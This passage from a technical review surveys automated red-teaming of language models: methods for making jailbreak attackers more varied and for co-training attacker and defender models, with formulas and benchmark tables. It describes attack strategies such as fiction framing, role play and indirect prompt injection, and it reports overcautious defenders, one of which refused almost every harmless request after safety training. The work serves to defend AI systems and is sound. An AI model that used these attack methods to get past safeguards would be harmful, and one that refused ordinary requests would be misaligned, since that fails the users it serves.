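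Removing the goal also has drawbacks. Cosine similarity ignores length, so if little remains after the subtraction, small and perhaps meaningless differences can look large. If some strategies suit particular goals, the subtraction may also remove information about strategy. The choice also affects how attackers rank. When Song and colleagues compared attacks on the same AdvBench goal, an attacker called TROJail came sixth of ten on the raw distance and first on the adjusted one. Attack diversity retention, the measure in Tava's experiments, uses raw distances between attacks on the same goal. The shared goal keeps all the similarities high, so a change of strategy lowers them only slightly.

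Counting strategies is more direct. In CoFiBreak, a language model labelled each turn of each successful attack using a list of 397 strategies. A larger sample will usually contain more strategies, so the researchers used a procedure from ecology for comparing numbers of species. They put each attacker's successes in random order 80 times and averaged how many different strategies had appeared after a given number of successes. The count depends on the list and the labeller, and it gives a strategy that appears once as much weight as one that appears a thousand times.

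None of these three measures shows whether two attacks exploit different weaknesses. A cross-attack test comes closer: researchers train one copy of the target on attacker A's output and another on attacker B's, then test each attacker against the copy trained on the other's attacks. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) used this test to compare its method with an earlier one. The new attacker succeeded 31.28% of the time against the target trained on the earlier method's attacks, while the earlier attacker succeeded 0.07% of the time against the target trained on the new method's attacks. The abstract presents this as an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%, but the two rates come from different attackers tested against different targets.

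Such a lopsided result is good evidence that the target learns something from one set of attacks that it doesn't learn from the other. Greater variety may be the reason, but a stronger attacker would also do better in both match-ups, and a target that had learned to refuse nearly everything would resist any attacker. The test also can't reveal a weakness that both attackers miss.

### Rewarding difference

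The most obvious way to keep attacks varied is to reward them for being new as well as successful. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) took this idea from curiosity-driven exploration, which gives a learning system extra reward for novelty. Their attacker loses reward when its attacks resemble those in earlier batches. They report that it covers more kinds of test cases than earlier methods and is at least as effective.

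A reward for novelty has to be balanced against the reward for success. Suppose an attack earns 1 for success plus twice its novelty. A failed attack with a novelty of 0.9 then earns 1.8, while a successful attack with a novelty of 0.1 earns only 1.2, so the attacker learns to write novel attacks that fail. If the weight on novelty is much smaller, the attacker goes back to repeating itself.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming*, from OpenAI, multiplies the rewards instead, so an attack has to score reasonably well on all of them. It also varies the goals before training the attacker.

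1. A language model writes thousands of attack goals, each with a criterion for judging whether a reply meets it. It can invent goals from a few examples or extract them from an existing collection of human attacks.
2. The attacker receives a goal and a plain example of an attack on it, which usually doesn't work. Its first attempt earns more for staying close to the example. Since the examples differ, this helps keep attacks on different goals apart.
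3. The attacker then makes further attempts on the same goal. It can see the earlier ones and how well they worked, and earns more for differing from the most similar of them.

The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{difference}} \times R_{\text{length}}.$$

The second factor applies only to the first attempt and the third only to later ones. If the other factors are equal, a near-copy with a success score of 0.9 and a difference score of 0.1 gets 0.09, while an attack with a success score of 0.5 and a difference score of 0.6 gets 0.30. The length factor penalises long attacks because the researchers found that an attacker could easily make its attacks count as different by adding arbitrary text.

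The attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5 and trained against GPT-4 Turbo. In testing, each made ten attempts at each of 654 goals held out of training. "Style distance" in the table is the distance after removing the goal.

| Attacker | Distance | Style distance | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Rewarded for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
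| Curiosity reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Varied goals and examples | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| The same, plus difference from earlier attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, but difference in style only | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The curiosity reward increased the distance fourfold, but the attacks still looked fairly uniform to a human reader. Its success rate varied across the three training runs, with a reported spread of 42 percentage points. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the curiosity reward, since the researchers who ran the comparison were proposing a competing method.

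The results for varied goals have a serious weakness, because the table counted a reply as a success if OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged it, whether or not it met the assigned goal. By the goal's own criterion, the attackers rewarded for difference succeeded only 3% of the time, and the one trained with varied goals and examples alone succeeded 15%. The success reward was the average of the moderation score and the goal-specific score, so an attacker could get half of it while ignoring the goal, and often did. Varied goals don't guarantee varied failures if the reward lets the attacker pursue an easier goal instead.

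The method worked better on indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in a web page or other material that a model reads while helping a user. No general moderation tool can judge these attacks, so the success reward came entirely from the goal-specific criterion. The untrained attacker succeeded 2% of the time. Training with varied goals and examples raised the rate to 32%, and adding a reward for difference in style raised it to 35% and increased the style distance from 0.56 to 0.62. The second gain is small compared with the variation between runs. Sample attacks also give some support for the style reward, since the attacker without it stayed close to its example on every attempt, while the attacker with it changed its approach to the text.

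*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* describes training an attacker with an extra reward for attacks unlike those collected from the untrained model. This diversity reward had the same weight as the reward for success. In one setting, it slightly lowered success on the training goals but improved variety and success on new goals. In the setting that had worked best without it, training collapsed and the attacker almost never succeeded. The researchers couldn't explain the collapse, and each result comes from a single run.

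The reward's design may be part of the problem. It compares each new attack with a fixed collection, not with the attacker's other new attacks, so a single unusual template could earn the reward every time. Even in the setting where measured variety improved, the researchers could not identify any new features when they read the attacks. They also found that the more successful of their trained attackers tended to produce more varied attacks, so greater success doesn't always mean less variety.

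### Making the wording more random

Another approach is to keep the attacker's choice of words uncertain. A language model's uncertainty about the next token is its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. The entropy is zero if the model is certain, and $\log k$ if it is choosing evenly among $k$ tokens. Training tends to lower it, so *Learning to Attack and Defend* tried two ways of preserving it in AdvGRPO.

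One method gave the attacker a bonus for higher entropy in the first five tokens, where an attack's framing usually begins. The bonus applied only when the average entropy of those tokens fell below 2, and it grew stronger when the attacker was doing badly. It was hard to tune. A maximum strength of 0.1 kept entropy at a moderate level, but at 0.15 the bonus overwhelmed the reward and the attacks became incoherent.

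The other method, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), rescales token updates instead of adding a bonus. It estimates which tokens' updates would raise entropy and which would lower it, then rescales the two groups so that their effects on entropy cancel out. In this experiment the two groups were already nearly balanced, so OPEFO had little to correct.

The researchers trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter attacker for 200 steps and had each write eight attacks per goal against GPT-4.1.

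| | No entropy control | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |

The bonus raised the attacker's uncertainty from the equivalent of an even choice among 2.8 tokens to one among 5, and lowered its success rate by about ten points. OPEFO left the dominant strategy in place, and almost every attack still presented the request as research for a novel. With the bonus, the attacker also framed requests around documentaries, screenplays, training courses and consultants, but the researchers judged these to be surface changes, since every version placed the harmful request inside an innocent fictional or professional setting. A finer list of strategies might separate a novelist from a security consultant, so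 the bonus may have made strategies slightly more varied, but it mainly made the wording more varied.

Entropy is a poor measure of how varied an attacker's strategies are, because the same story can be worded in many ways. An attacker that chooses evenly among three tokens at 50 points in a message can write about $7 \times 10^{23}$ versions of the same story.

### Reserving a place for each kind of attack

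Reserving a place for each kind of attack stops an attacker from replacing all its other attacks with its best one. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan and colleagues, 2024) keeps an archive with one cell for each type of attack, such as role play aimed at one category of harm. The search takes an attack from the archive, has a language model rewrite it to fit a particular cell, and tests the result. If the new attack does better than the one already in that cell, it replaces it. Even a very successful role-play attack never competes with an attack that uses slang, so the archive keeps both.

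This deliberately widens the range of attack strategies, but only along dimensions that people have defined. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* notes that the method requires more human effort to define them. An empty cell shows where the search has failed, which an average distance can't do. But the method doesn't reward finding a second, different way to succeed within the same cell.

*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) trained ten separate attackers, one for each of Rainbow Teaming's ten styles, which include slang, misspellings, role play, emotional manipulation and historical scenarios. Each attacker is a small set of parameters added to the same seven-billion-parameter model. During training, each attacker was rewarded for writing prompts in its assigned style that a safety classifier rated unsafe, and no prompts were sent to a target model.

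When testing a target, Red-Bandit has to decide which style to try next. One of its selection rules, the upper confidence bound, gives style $i$ the score

$$\bar{X}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar{X}_i$ is the style's success rate so far, $n_i$ the number of times it has been tried, $t$ the total number of trials, and $c$ is $\sqrt{2}$. After 100 trials, a style that has succeeded in 60% of 50 attempts scores about 1.03. One that has succeeded in 20% of five attempts scores about 1.56, so it goes next. The rule keeps returning to neglected styles until there is enough evidence to drop them.

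With ten attempts per AdvBench goal, this version succeeded on 93.3% of goals against GPT-4o, compared with 82.4% for the best earlier attacker in the comparison. With one attempt, it succeeded on 29.8%, compared with 48.2%, because trying a poor style uses up the only attempt. The true rates are probably lower, since the judge counted any reply that contained none of a list of refusal phrases as a success.

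The two selection rules that Ziakas and colleagues tried often favoured different styles, which is a reason for caution about their suggestion that the chosen styles reveal each target's weaknesses. On GPT-4o, the upper confidence bound rule chose historical scenarios most often, at 23.7% of attempts. A greedier rule, which usually repeats whatever has worked best so far, chose slang for 45.8% and historical scenarios for 24.3%. The greedier rule can settle on a style because of an early lucky success.

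For an overseer who wants variety, choosing attack styles at random may be the most useful option. With one attempt per goal against a Llama model, the ten trained attackers succeeded on 55.8% of goals when styles were chosen at random, compared with 58.7% under the selection rule. Random choice used the ten styles almost evenly and lowered the success rate by only about three percentage points. But the paper measures variety by which specialist was chosen, and each specialist could still repeat itself within its style.

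### Sampling in proportion to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the highest reward. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, instead learns to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward, so an attack with half the reward of another should appear half as often. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) trains attackers this way, then adds a second, smoothing phase of training. It reports that the attacks worked on a wide range of targets, and that targets trained on these attacks resisted attackers built with other reinforcement learning methods.

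The reward in proportion to which the attacker samples is not the judge's score itself. As Yun and colleagues write it, the quantity is

$$R(x) = p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $r(x)$ is the judge's average score for replies to attack $x$, and $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reference model's probability of writing it. Training reduces the loss

$$\big(\log p(x) + \log Z - \log R(x)\big)^2,$$

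where $p(x)$ is the attacker's probability and $Z$ is a learned constant. If the loss is zero for every attack, then $p(x) = R(x)/Z$. This is the same distribution that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is trying to reach. At $\beta = 0.1$, the three attack types in the earlier worked example should make up 78%, 17% and 4% of the output under either method. At $\beta = 0.02$, both should use the first type 99.6% of the time. A flow network does not make a collapsed target distribution any more varied.

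The methods differ in which attacks they can train on. Methods such as GRPO learn from attacks that the current attacker has just written. Suppose the third type should make up 4% of attacks, but the attacker now writes it only 0.1% of the time. A batch of 100 new attacks has about a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the attacker learns nothing about that type. The flow network's loss can be calculated for any attack, regardless of its source, so training can reuse a stored example of the third type and raise its probability if it is too low.

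Stored examples preserve what the attacker has already found, but they don't help it find anything new. In Yun and colleagues' tests, the flow-network attacker concentrated on weaknesses that were easy to discover. Three sample prompts were near-paraphrases: two asked how to find somebody's home address, and the third asked about a specific person's location. This suggests that the method can preserve several strategies once the attacker knows them, but much of the variety it produces may still be in wording.

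Flow networks can also be unstable. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, point to the estimate of $Z$ and to unreliable rewards as sources of trouble. The exponential makes small judging errors expensive. If the judge overrates a reply by 0.1, the attack's intended probability relative to others rises by a factor of 2.7 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 148 at $\beta = 0.02$. Their method compares attacks in pairs. Since $Z$ is the same for both attacks, it cancels out when one equation is subtracted from the other, leaving a condition on their ratio:

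$$\log\frac{p(x)}{p(x')} = \log\frac{R(x)}{R(x')}.$$

The method also masks unreliable rewards and adds a term that discourages gibberish. Kwon and colleagues report more stable training and strong results for both attack success and variety. The ideal distribution stays the same, so this method too improves the optimisation.

### Making old attacks stop working

All the remedies so far leave the target alone. Active Attacks changes the target so that the attacker has to look elsewhere.

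1. The attacker trains against the target, and the system stores every attack whose score passes a threshold.
2. At regular intervals, the target writes refusals to the stored attacks and trains on them.
3. The attacker returns to its original parameters and starts again with an empty memory, while the collection of successful attacks is kept.

The worked example shows why this could help. Suppose the first attacker settles on the type that works 60% of the time. Once the target has learned to refuse it, the best remaining type is the one that works 50% of the time, and after the next repair it is the one that works 40% of the time. Each attacker may be just as repetitive as before, but the attacks collected over the three rounds include all three types.

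Resetting the attacker matters because an attacker that has specialized in the first type of attack may rarely try the others. Tava's co-trained attacker still lost its variety, perhaps partly because it was never reset, even though its defender kept learning. Yun and colleagues train a final target on the whole collection of attacks at once, so that the order of discovery doesn't bias it.

They used a 1.5-billion-parameter attacker against four targets with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They then trained the targets on each method's attacks and measured how often the targets resisted attacks from a range of methods.

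| Source of the target's training attacks | Attacks resisted, average of four targets |
|---|---|
| No added safety training | 39.6% |
| Reinforcement learning for success (REINFORCE) | 81.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty reward | 82.9% |
| Flow network | 91.0% |
| Flow network with Active Attacks | 99.7% |

The novelty reward made little difference, and the 1.4-point gap is well within the variation between runs. Active Attacks cut the remaining failures from 9% to 0.3%. The version of *Active Attacks* presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026 reports only 6% extra computation.

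This is the strongest evidence here that a remedy changes what the target learns, because it doesn't depend on a distance between texts or a list of strategies. But the same classifier, Llama Guard 2, supplied the reward and measured whether the target had resisted, so some of the attacks found later may be classifier errors. Some of the new attacks may also be mild. Two of the three sample prompts from Active Attacks were yes-or-no questions about whether a hostile wish or feeling is wrong. A high rate of resistance also doesn't show whether the target has become too quick to refuse harmless questions.

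### Rewarding neglected strategies

*Learning to Attack and Defend* concluded from its failed entropy experiments that restoring variety probably requires a reward based on strategy or meaning. CoFiBreak, which shares several researchers with SEMA, tests this idea. Like SEMA, its attacker writes a whole conversation in advance and trains with GRPO. CoFiBreak adds rewards at two levels, one for the choice of strategy and one for how the attacker carries it out.

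At the first level, a language model labels the strategies in every turn. Let $p_{i,k}$ be strategy $k$'s share of the labels in attack $i$, and $\bar{p}_k$ its average share in the group. The attack earns

$$R_i = -\sum_k p_{i,k}\log \bar{p}_k \;-\; \alpha\left(-\sum_k p_{i,k}\log p_{i,k}\right).$$

The first term is large if the attack uses strategies that are rare in the rest of the group. The second, with $\alpha = 0.3$, slightly favours attacks that concentrate on a few strategies over those that use a little of each. Suppose three attacks in a group use only fiction and a fourth uses only an appeal to authority. The average shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so each attack that uses fiction scores $-\log 0.75$, or 0.29, and the fourth scores $-\log 0.25$, or 1.39.

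An attacker could earn this reward while using the same persona and layout for every strategy. The second level therefore rewards an attack for its distance, in the goal-erased embedding space, from both the closest attack in the group and similar attacks stored from earlier training. The comparison with stored attacks discourages the attacker from reusing one template across goals.

Only attacks that pass an effectiveness threshold can earn either kind of diversity reward. This prevents the attacker from earning reward for novel attacks that fail, as it could if success and novelty were simply added together.

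Song and colleagues trained their attacker against an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The table compares this attacker with SEMA on HarmBench, which neither had trained on. Each pair of percentages gives the share of goals reached with one attempt and with ten.

| | SEMA | CoFiBreak |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.6% / 98.1% | 68.6% / 98.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.3% / 24.5% | 13.2% / 52.8% |
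| GPT-5-mini | 5.7% / 23.3% | 10.7% / 35.2% |
| Goal-erased distance | 0.197 | 0.363 |

The extra variety didn't improve the success rate on the training target, but it roughly doubled the single-attempt success rate on the two targets that the attacker hadn't seen. A plausible reason is that different targets fail under different strategies, as Song and colleagues found when they labelled the successful attacks. An attacker that has learned only what works on one small model has fewer strategies to try on others. The benefit wasn't universal, since SEMA did better than CoFiBreak on AdvBench goals against GPT-5-mini.

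CoFiBreak also used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as SEMA in the same number of successful attacks on three unseen targets. This count used the list of 397 strategies, which is separate from the list used for the training reward. The count is therefore better evidence of more varied strategies than the goal-erased distance, which the attacker was trained to increase.

The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time, using 30 HarmBench goals and five attacks on each.

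| Version | Goals reached with one attempt | With five | Distance between attacks on the same goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 66.7% | 93.3% | 0.259 |
| No strategy reward | 57.3% | 90.0% | 0.235 |
| No embedding rewards | 60.0% | 93.3% | 0.177 |
| No effectiveness threshold | 41.3% | 86.7% | 0.321 |
| Goal not erased | 70.7% | 100% | 0.220 |

Removing the threshold produced the most varied but least successful attacks, as expected from the problem with simple novelty rewards. Erasing the goal increased variety but lowered success somewhat, although with only 30 goals, each one is worth 3.3 points in the five-attempt column. The strategy reward barely changed the distance, but it may still have widened the range of strategies, because Song and colleagues found that raw distance is insensitive to strategy. Counting the strategies in each version's attacks would be a better test.

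The weight given to the diversity rewards also affects how many goals the attacker reaches. It reached all 30 goals within five attempts at about a third of the usual weight, but only 73.3% of them at about twice the usual weight. Labelling strategies and calculating the rewards cost about $24 per training run, and neither step is needed once the attacker is trained.

CoFiBreak has the best evidence of a wider range of strategies, but it rewards only strategies on a fixed list, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that it can't add new ones during training. Rainbow Teaming's cells and Red-Bandit's specialists have the same limitation. Active Attacks can reward a strategy that nobody has named, provided the judge detects the harm, but its users then have to work out what the attacker has found. The two approaches could be combined, since a strategy reward changes how each attacker searches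 and retraining the target changes which attacks are left to find.

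## Training attacker and defender together

Active Attacks periodically retrains its target to resist attacks and restarts the attacker each time. Co-training trains both models together, so each learns against the other's current abilities. The attacker's reward is much the same as it is against a fixed target, but the defender needs its own reward. If that reward only penalizes harmful answers, the defender can maximize it by refusing every request.

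### Why refusing everything must not pay

AdvGRPO, the method in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, gives the defender a reward of $1-\mathcal{A}$ for each reply to an attack, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the attack score from 0 to 1. A refusal earns about 1 and full compliance about 0. If the defender saw only attacks, it could earn the maximum by refusing everything. Half of each training batch therefore consists of harmless requests, for which the reward is a helpfulness score,

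$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{a\,d}{100},$$

where $a$ and $d$ are the judge's marks out of 10 for addressing the request and for detail. A refusal scores close to zero. A defender that refuses everything now averages about 0.5, while one that refuses every attack and gets two marks of 9 on each harmless request averages about 0.9.

If the defender refuses a harmless request in all eight attempts, every attempt gets the same score and GRPO doesn't correct the mistake. It is therefore safest to include harmless requests from the beginning, while the defender still answers most of them.

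Over-refusal can be extreme. Liu and colleagues tested LLM-LAT, another safety training method, on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The method removed nearly all harmful replies, but the model also went from answering 92.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest to answering 0.4%. These requests look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer.

The wording of the harmless requests matters too. AdvGRPO presents them plainly but disguises its attacks as stories or professional requests, so a defender could earn a high reward by refusing anything written in those styles. Tava found that co-trained defenders refused at most two more of 56 harmless requests than before training. This suggests that they still follow ordinary instructions, but the test couldn't detect this problem because those requests weren't disguised either. One remedy is to have the attacker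 also rewrite harmless requests so that they look suspicious but remain harmless, which forces the defender to work out what a prompt is asking for.

### Taking turns or updating together

MART (multi-round automatic red-teaming, 2023), an early co-training system, alternates between improving the attacker and improving its target. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues describe the usual procedure in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025): train an attacker, train the defender on its attacks, and repeat until the results settle. They consider it inefficient and potentially unstable. An attacker may spend most of a round perfecting an attack that the next version of the defender will refuse.

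Updating both models at every step removes that delay, but it gives each model a constantly changing opponent and makes the training scores harder to interpret. The attacker's success rate can fall because the attacker got worse or because the defender got better. As a compromise, AdvGRPO trains one model for ten steps while the other stays frozen, then swaps them.

Developers also have to choose whether to train two separate models or one model that plays both roles. A single model takes less memory, but every update that improves it as an attacker also changes it as a defender.

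### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, which Liu and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, uses self-play. A theorem about the game's Nash equilibrium motivates the design. One round has four steps.

1. The model receives the attacker's instructions and a seed request from WildJailbreak. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful and half are harmless. The model reasons privately, then rewrites the seed to disguise its nature while keeping its intent.
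2. The same model, now with the defender's instructions, sees only the rewritten prompt. It reasons privately and replies.
3. A classifier called WildGuard labels the prompt as harmful or harmless, the reply as harmful or harmless, and the reply as a refusal or not.
4. Training updates the model's parameters using the results for both roles.

The defender gains or loses an amount $h$ depending on whether its reply is harmless, and an amount $f$ depending on whether it was right to refuse.

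| Prompt | Reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | $h + f$ |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | $h - f$ |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | $-h - f$ |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | $h + f$ |
| Harmless | Refusal | $h - f$ |

The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, so the attacker can win by drawing out a harmful answer or by provoking a needless refusal. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a defender that refuses everything gets an average reward of $h$, and one that always responds correctly gets $h + f$. The size of $f$ therefore determines how much reward the defender loses by over-refusing.

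The attacker gets a separate reward if WildGuard gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the seed. This reward stops the attacker from turning harmful requests into harmless ones. But if the attacker disguises a harmful request so well that WildGuard labels the prompt harmless, the attacker loses this reward, and the defender loses $f$ if it correctly refuses. Training therefore discourages disguises that fool the classifier, and these may be among the most dangerous.

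Sharing one set of parameters creates another problem when one role is winning more often. Suppose the attacker wins one of four rounds, with rewards of −1, −1, −1 and +1, while the defender gets the opposite. If training pooled all eight rewards, the average advantage would be −0.5 for the attacker's outputs and +0.5 for the defender's. The model would become less likely to write most of its attacks simply because the defender was ahead. Self-RedTeam normalises rewards separately for each role, so the attacker's failures get an advantage of −0.58 and its success gets +1.73. Liu and colleagues found separate normalisation critical for learning both roles.

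The game reward also doesn't measure whether an answer is pleasant or useful. After self-play, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate against GPT-4o's replies on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues therefore mixed in fine-tuning on 30,000 replies that the original model had written to other prompts. The win rate recovered to 38.1%, but the share of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts that drew a harmful reply rose from 27.2% to 37.2%, still below the original model's 74.2%.

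To see what the live attacker contributed, they also trained a defender on a fixed set of prompts, with the same extra fine-tuning. This defender gave harmful replies to 50.5% of the WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 37.2% for the self-play defender. On HarmBench the figures were 8.4% and 6.4%, and on the jailbreak prompts in DAN they were 10.4% and 10.6%. Self-play helped most on WildJailbreak, the collection that had supplied its seeds.

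The improvement doesn't seem to depend on fooling WildGuard. When Liu and colleagues trained with a different classifier and still tested with WildGuard, most safety results improved further. But the defenders remained vulnerable to a capable attacker. X-Teaming, a method in which one model plans a conversation and another carries it out, achieved 88% of its attack goals against the original Qwen2.5-7B and 80% against the version trained through self-play.

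### Two models and a different game

In AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues train two separate models at the same time. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted will necessarily be unsafe as a defender. Self-RedTeam's results show that such a model can still become much safer in its replies to users. However, if the model is released, users may be able to get it to write attacks with the right instructions, because it was also trained as an attacker.

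AdvGame trains the defender to answer harmless requests helpfully and to deflect harmful ones by offering safe, related information. It rewards the attacker when the defender gives a helpful answer to a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. If the attacker's reward were the exact opposite of the defender's, the attacker could earn it by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which AdvGame does not reward.

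The judge compares pairs of outputs instead of scoring them one at a time, because language models are better at picking the better of two replies than at giving consistent scores.

1. The attacker rewrites a seed request in two ways.
2. The judge checks whether each version keeps the seed's meaning, and the system drops any that don't.
3. The defender replies twice to each remaining prompt, and the judge chooses the better reply.
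4. The judge compares the better reply to one prompt with the better reply to the other, and chooses the prompt that served the attacker best. If only one prompt kept the seed's meaning, that prompt wins automatically.
5. Both models train on the winners and losers.

In the third and fourth steps, the judge is given the seed and the replies but not the rewritten prompts, which gives the attacker fewer ways to manipulate it. The check in the second step is needed because the judge doesn't have those prompts. If the attacker replaced one harmless request with another, the judge would treat the defender's helpful answer as a deflection of the original request.

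Both models learn by direct preference optimization (DPO). For a prompt $x$ with a winning reply $y_w$ and a losing reply $y_l$, the defender's loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the defender, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its starting version, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. If the defender doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser, then with $\beta = 0.1$, the value in AdvGame, the loss falls to 0.626. Training can reduce it further by widening the gap. Unlike GRPO, DPO doesn't require outputs from the latest version of the model, so AdvGame generates them with a running average of recent versions. Paulus and colleagues found that this made training much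 more stable.

AdvGame also tested GRPO with two models, using scores instead of preferences. For the Qwen2.5-7B defender, 14.9% of HarmBench's adversarial prompts and 31.7% of DAN prompts drew harmful replies, compared with 4.7% and 10.3% under DPO, and 16.8% and 36.3% for Self-RedTeam. Most of AdvGame's lead over Self-RedTeam on these two collections therefore appeared only with the switch to preferences, not with the separate models or the changed attacker reward. The two systems also trained with different judges, which may have affected the comparison.

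A Llama defender trained with GRPO had failure rates of only 1.7% on HarmBench's harmful prompts and 0.3% on DAN's, but it answered just 45.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, down from 98.8%. The DPO version answered 69.9% of the harmless prompts, but its failure rate on DAN fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%. Both versions had trained on harmless requests that the attacker had disguised, so including such requests evidently doesn't guarantee that a defender will keep answering them. A training method that works on one model may also work much less well on another.

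### Giving the attacker a head start

AdvGRPO again uses GRPO and alternating updates. Its defender starts as the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, but its attacker has already learned to attack a fixed target with single messages. The researchers report that if both models start untrained, the defender dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new attacks.

A weak attacker also gives the defender little to learn from. Suppose each attack has a 2% chance of drawing a harmful reply. In a group of eight replies, there is an 85% chance that none is harmful, in which case the defender gets nearly the full reward for all eight. If the chance of a harmful reply is 70%, about 94% of groups contain both harmful and harmless replies, and the defender can learn from the contrast.

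To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and trained each version three times for 300 steps. The table shows the average share of adversarial prompts that drew a harmful reply, with the standard deviation across the three runs, and the average share of XSTest's harmless requests that the defender answered.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | XSTest answered |
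|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% ± 5.8 | 95.6% |
| Rewards added without GDPO | 5.9% ± 5.0 | 30.4% ± 14.9 | 27.3% ± 4.3 | 96.8% |
| Swapping after every step | 6.0% ± 1.8 | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 28.2% ± 5.9 | 96.3% |
| Untrained attacker at the start | 7.1% ± 1.5 | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 29.4% ± 6.0 | 96.9% |

Every change raised the average failure rate on all three collections, and starting with an untrained attacker raised it most. But with only three runs per version, many of the differences could be due to chance, especially on WildJailbreak, where some versions' results varied widely. Swapping after every step made so little difference on WildJailbreak and HarmBench that there is no strong reason in the table to prefer ten-step turns.

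The defender still improved when the attacker started untrained. Before training, the defender's failure rates were 18.8% on HarmBench, 85.9% on WildJailbreak and 39.3% on DAN. Without a head start for the attacker, co-training achieved about 84% of the full method's improvement on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, and 60% of its improvement on DAN. The head start seems to matter most for attacks unlike the ones used in training.

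A stronger attacker model may help in the same way. With a 7-billion-parameter attacker, the defender gave harmful replies to 8.1% of HarmBench prompts and 31.7% of WildJailbreak prompts. With a 14-billion-parameter attacker, the rates fell to 4.7% and 21.2%. But the share of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that the defender answered also fell, from 95.6% to 88.8%, so it may be safer partly because it refuses more often. Each result comes from a single run.

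### Results that don't share a baseline

*Learning to Attack and Defend* compares its defenders with those of Self-RedTeam and AdvGame. All the defenders are versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The first three columns give the share of adversarial prompts that got a harmful reply, and the last two give the share of harmless requests that the defender answered.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildJailbreak, harmless | XSTest, harmless |
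|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before co-training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

The table suggests that Self-RedTeam barely improved the model on HarmBench and DAN while making it refuse many more harmless requests. But Liu and colleagues report safety improvements of up to 95%.

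Part of the explanation is how they calculated that number. It matches the result for a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, on plain harmful requests from the WildGuardTest collection. Harmful replies fell from 6.3% to 0.3%, a relative reduction of about 95% but only six percentage points. On HarmBench's harder adversarial prompts, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful replies fell from 27.8% to 16.1%, a relative reduction of 42%.

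The table's first row is also a misleading baseline for two of the other rows. The AdvGRPO researchers measured the original model and their own defenders, but copied those two rows from the AdvGame paper. Paulus and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge for every collection in that paper, while the AdvGRPO researchers used the classifier recommended for each one. The original model failed on 18.8% of HarmBench's adversarial prompts in the AdvGRPO tests and 31.6% in the AdvGame tests. It answered 95.6% of XSTest's harmless requests in the AdvGRPO tests and 82.4% in the AdvGame tests. The next table compares each defender with the original model as measured in the same paper.

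| Defender | Source of both measurements | HarmBench | DAN | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Liu and colleagues | 27.8% → 16.1% | 39.0% → 22.2% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| Self-RedTeam | Paulus and colleagues | 31.6% → 16.8% | 36.3% → 36.3% | 82.4% → 82.8% |
| AdvGame | Paulus and colleagues | 31.6% → 4.7% | 36.3% → 10.3% | 82.4% → 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | *Learning to Attack and Defend* | 18.8% → 4.7% | 39.3% → 24.0% | 95.6% → 93.6% |

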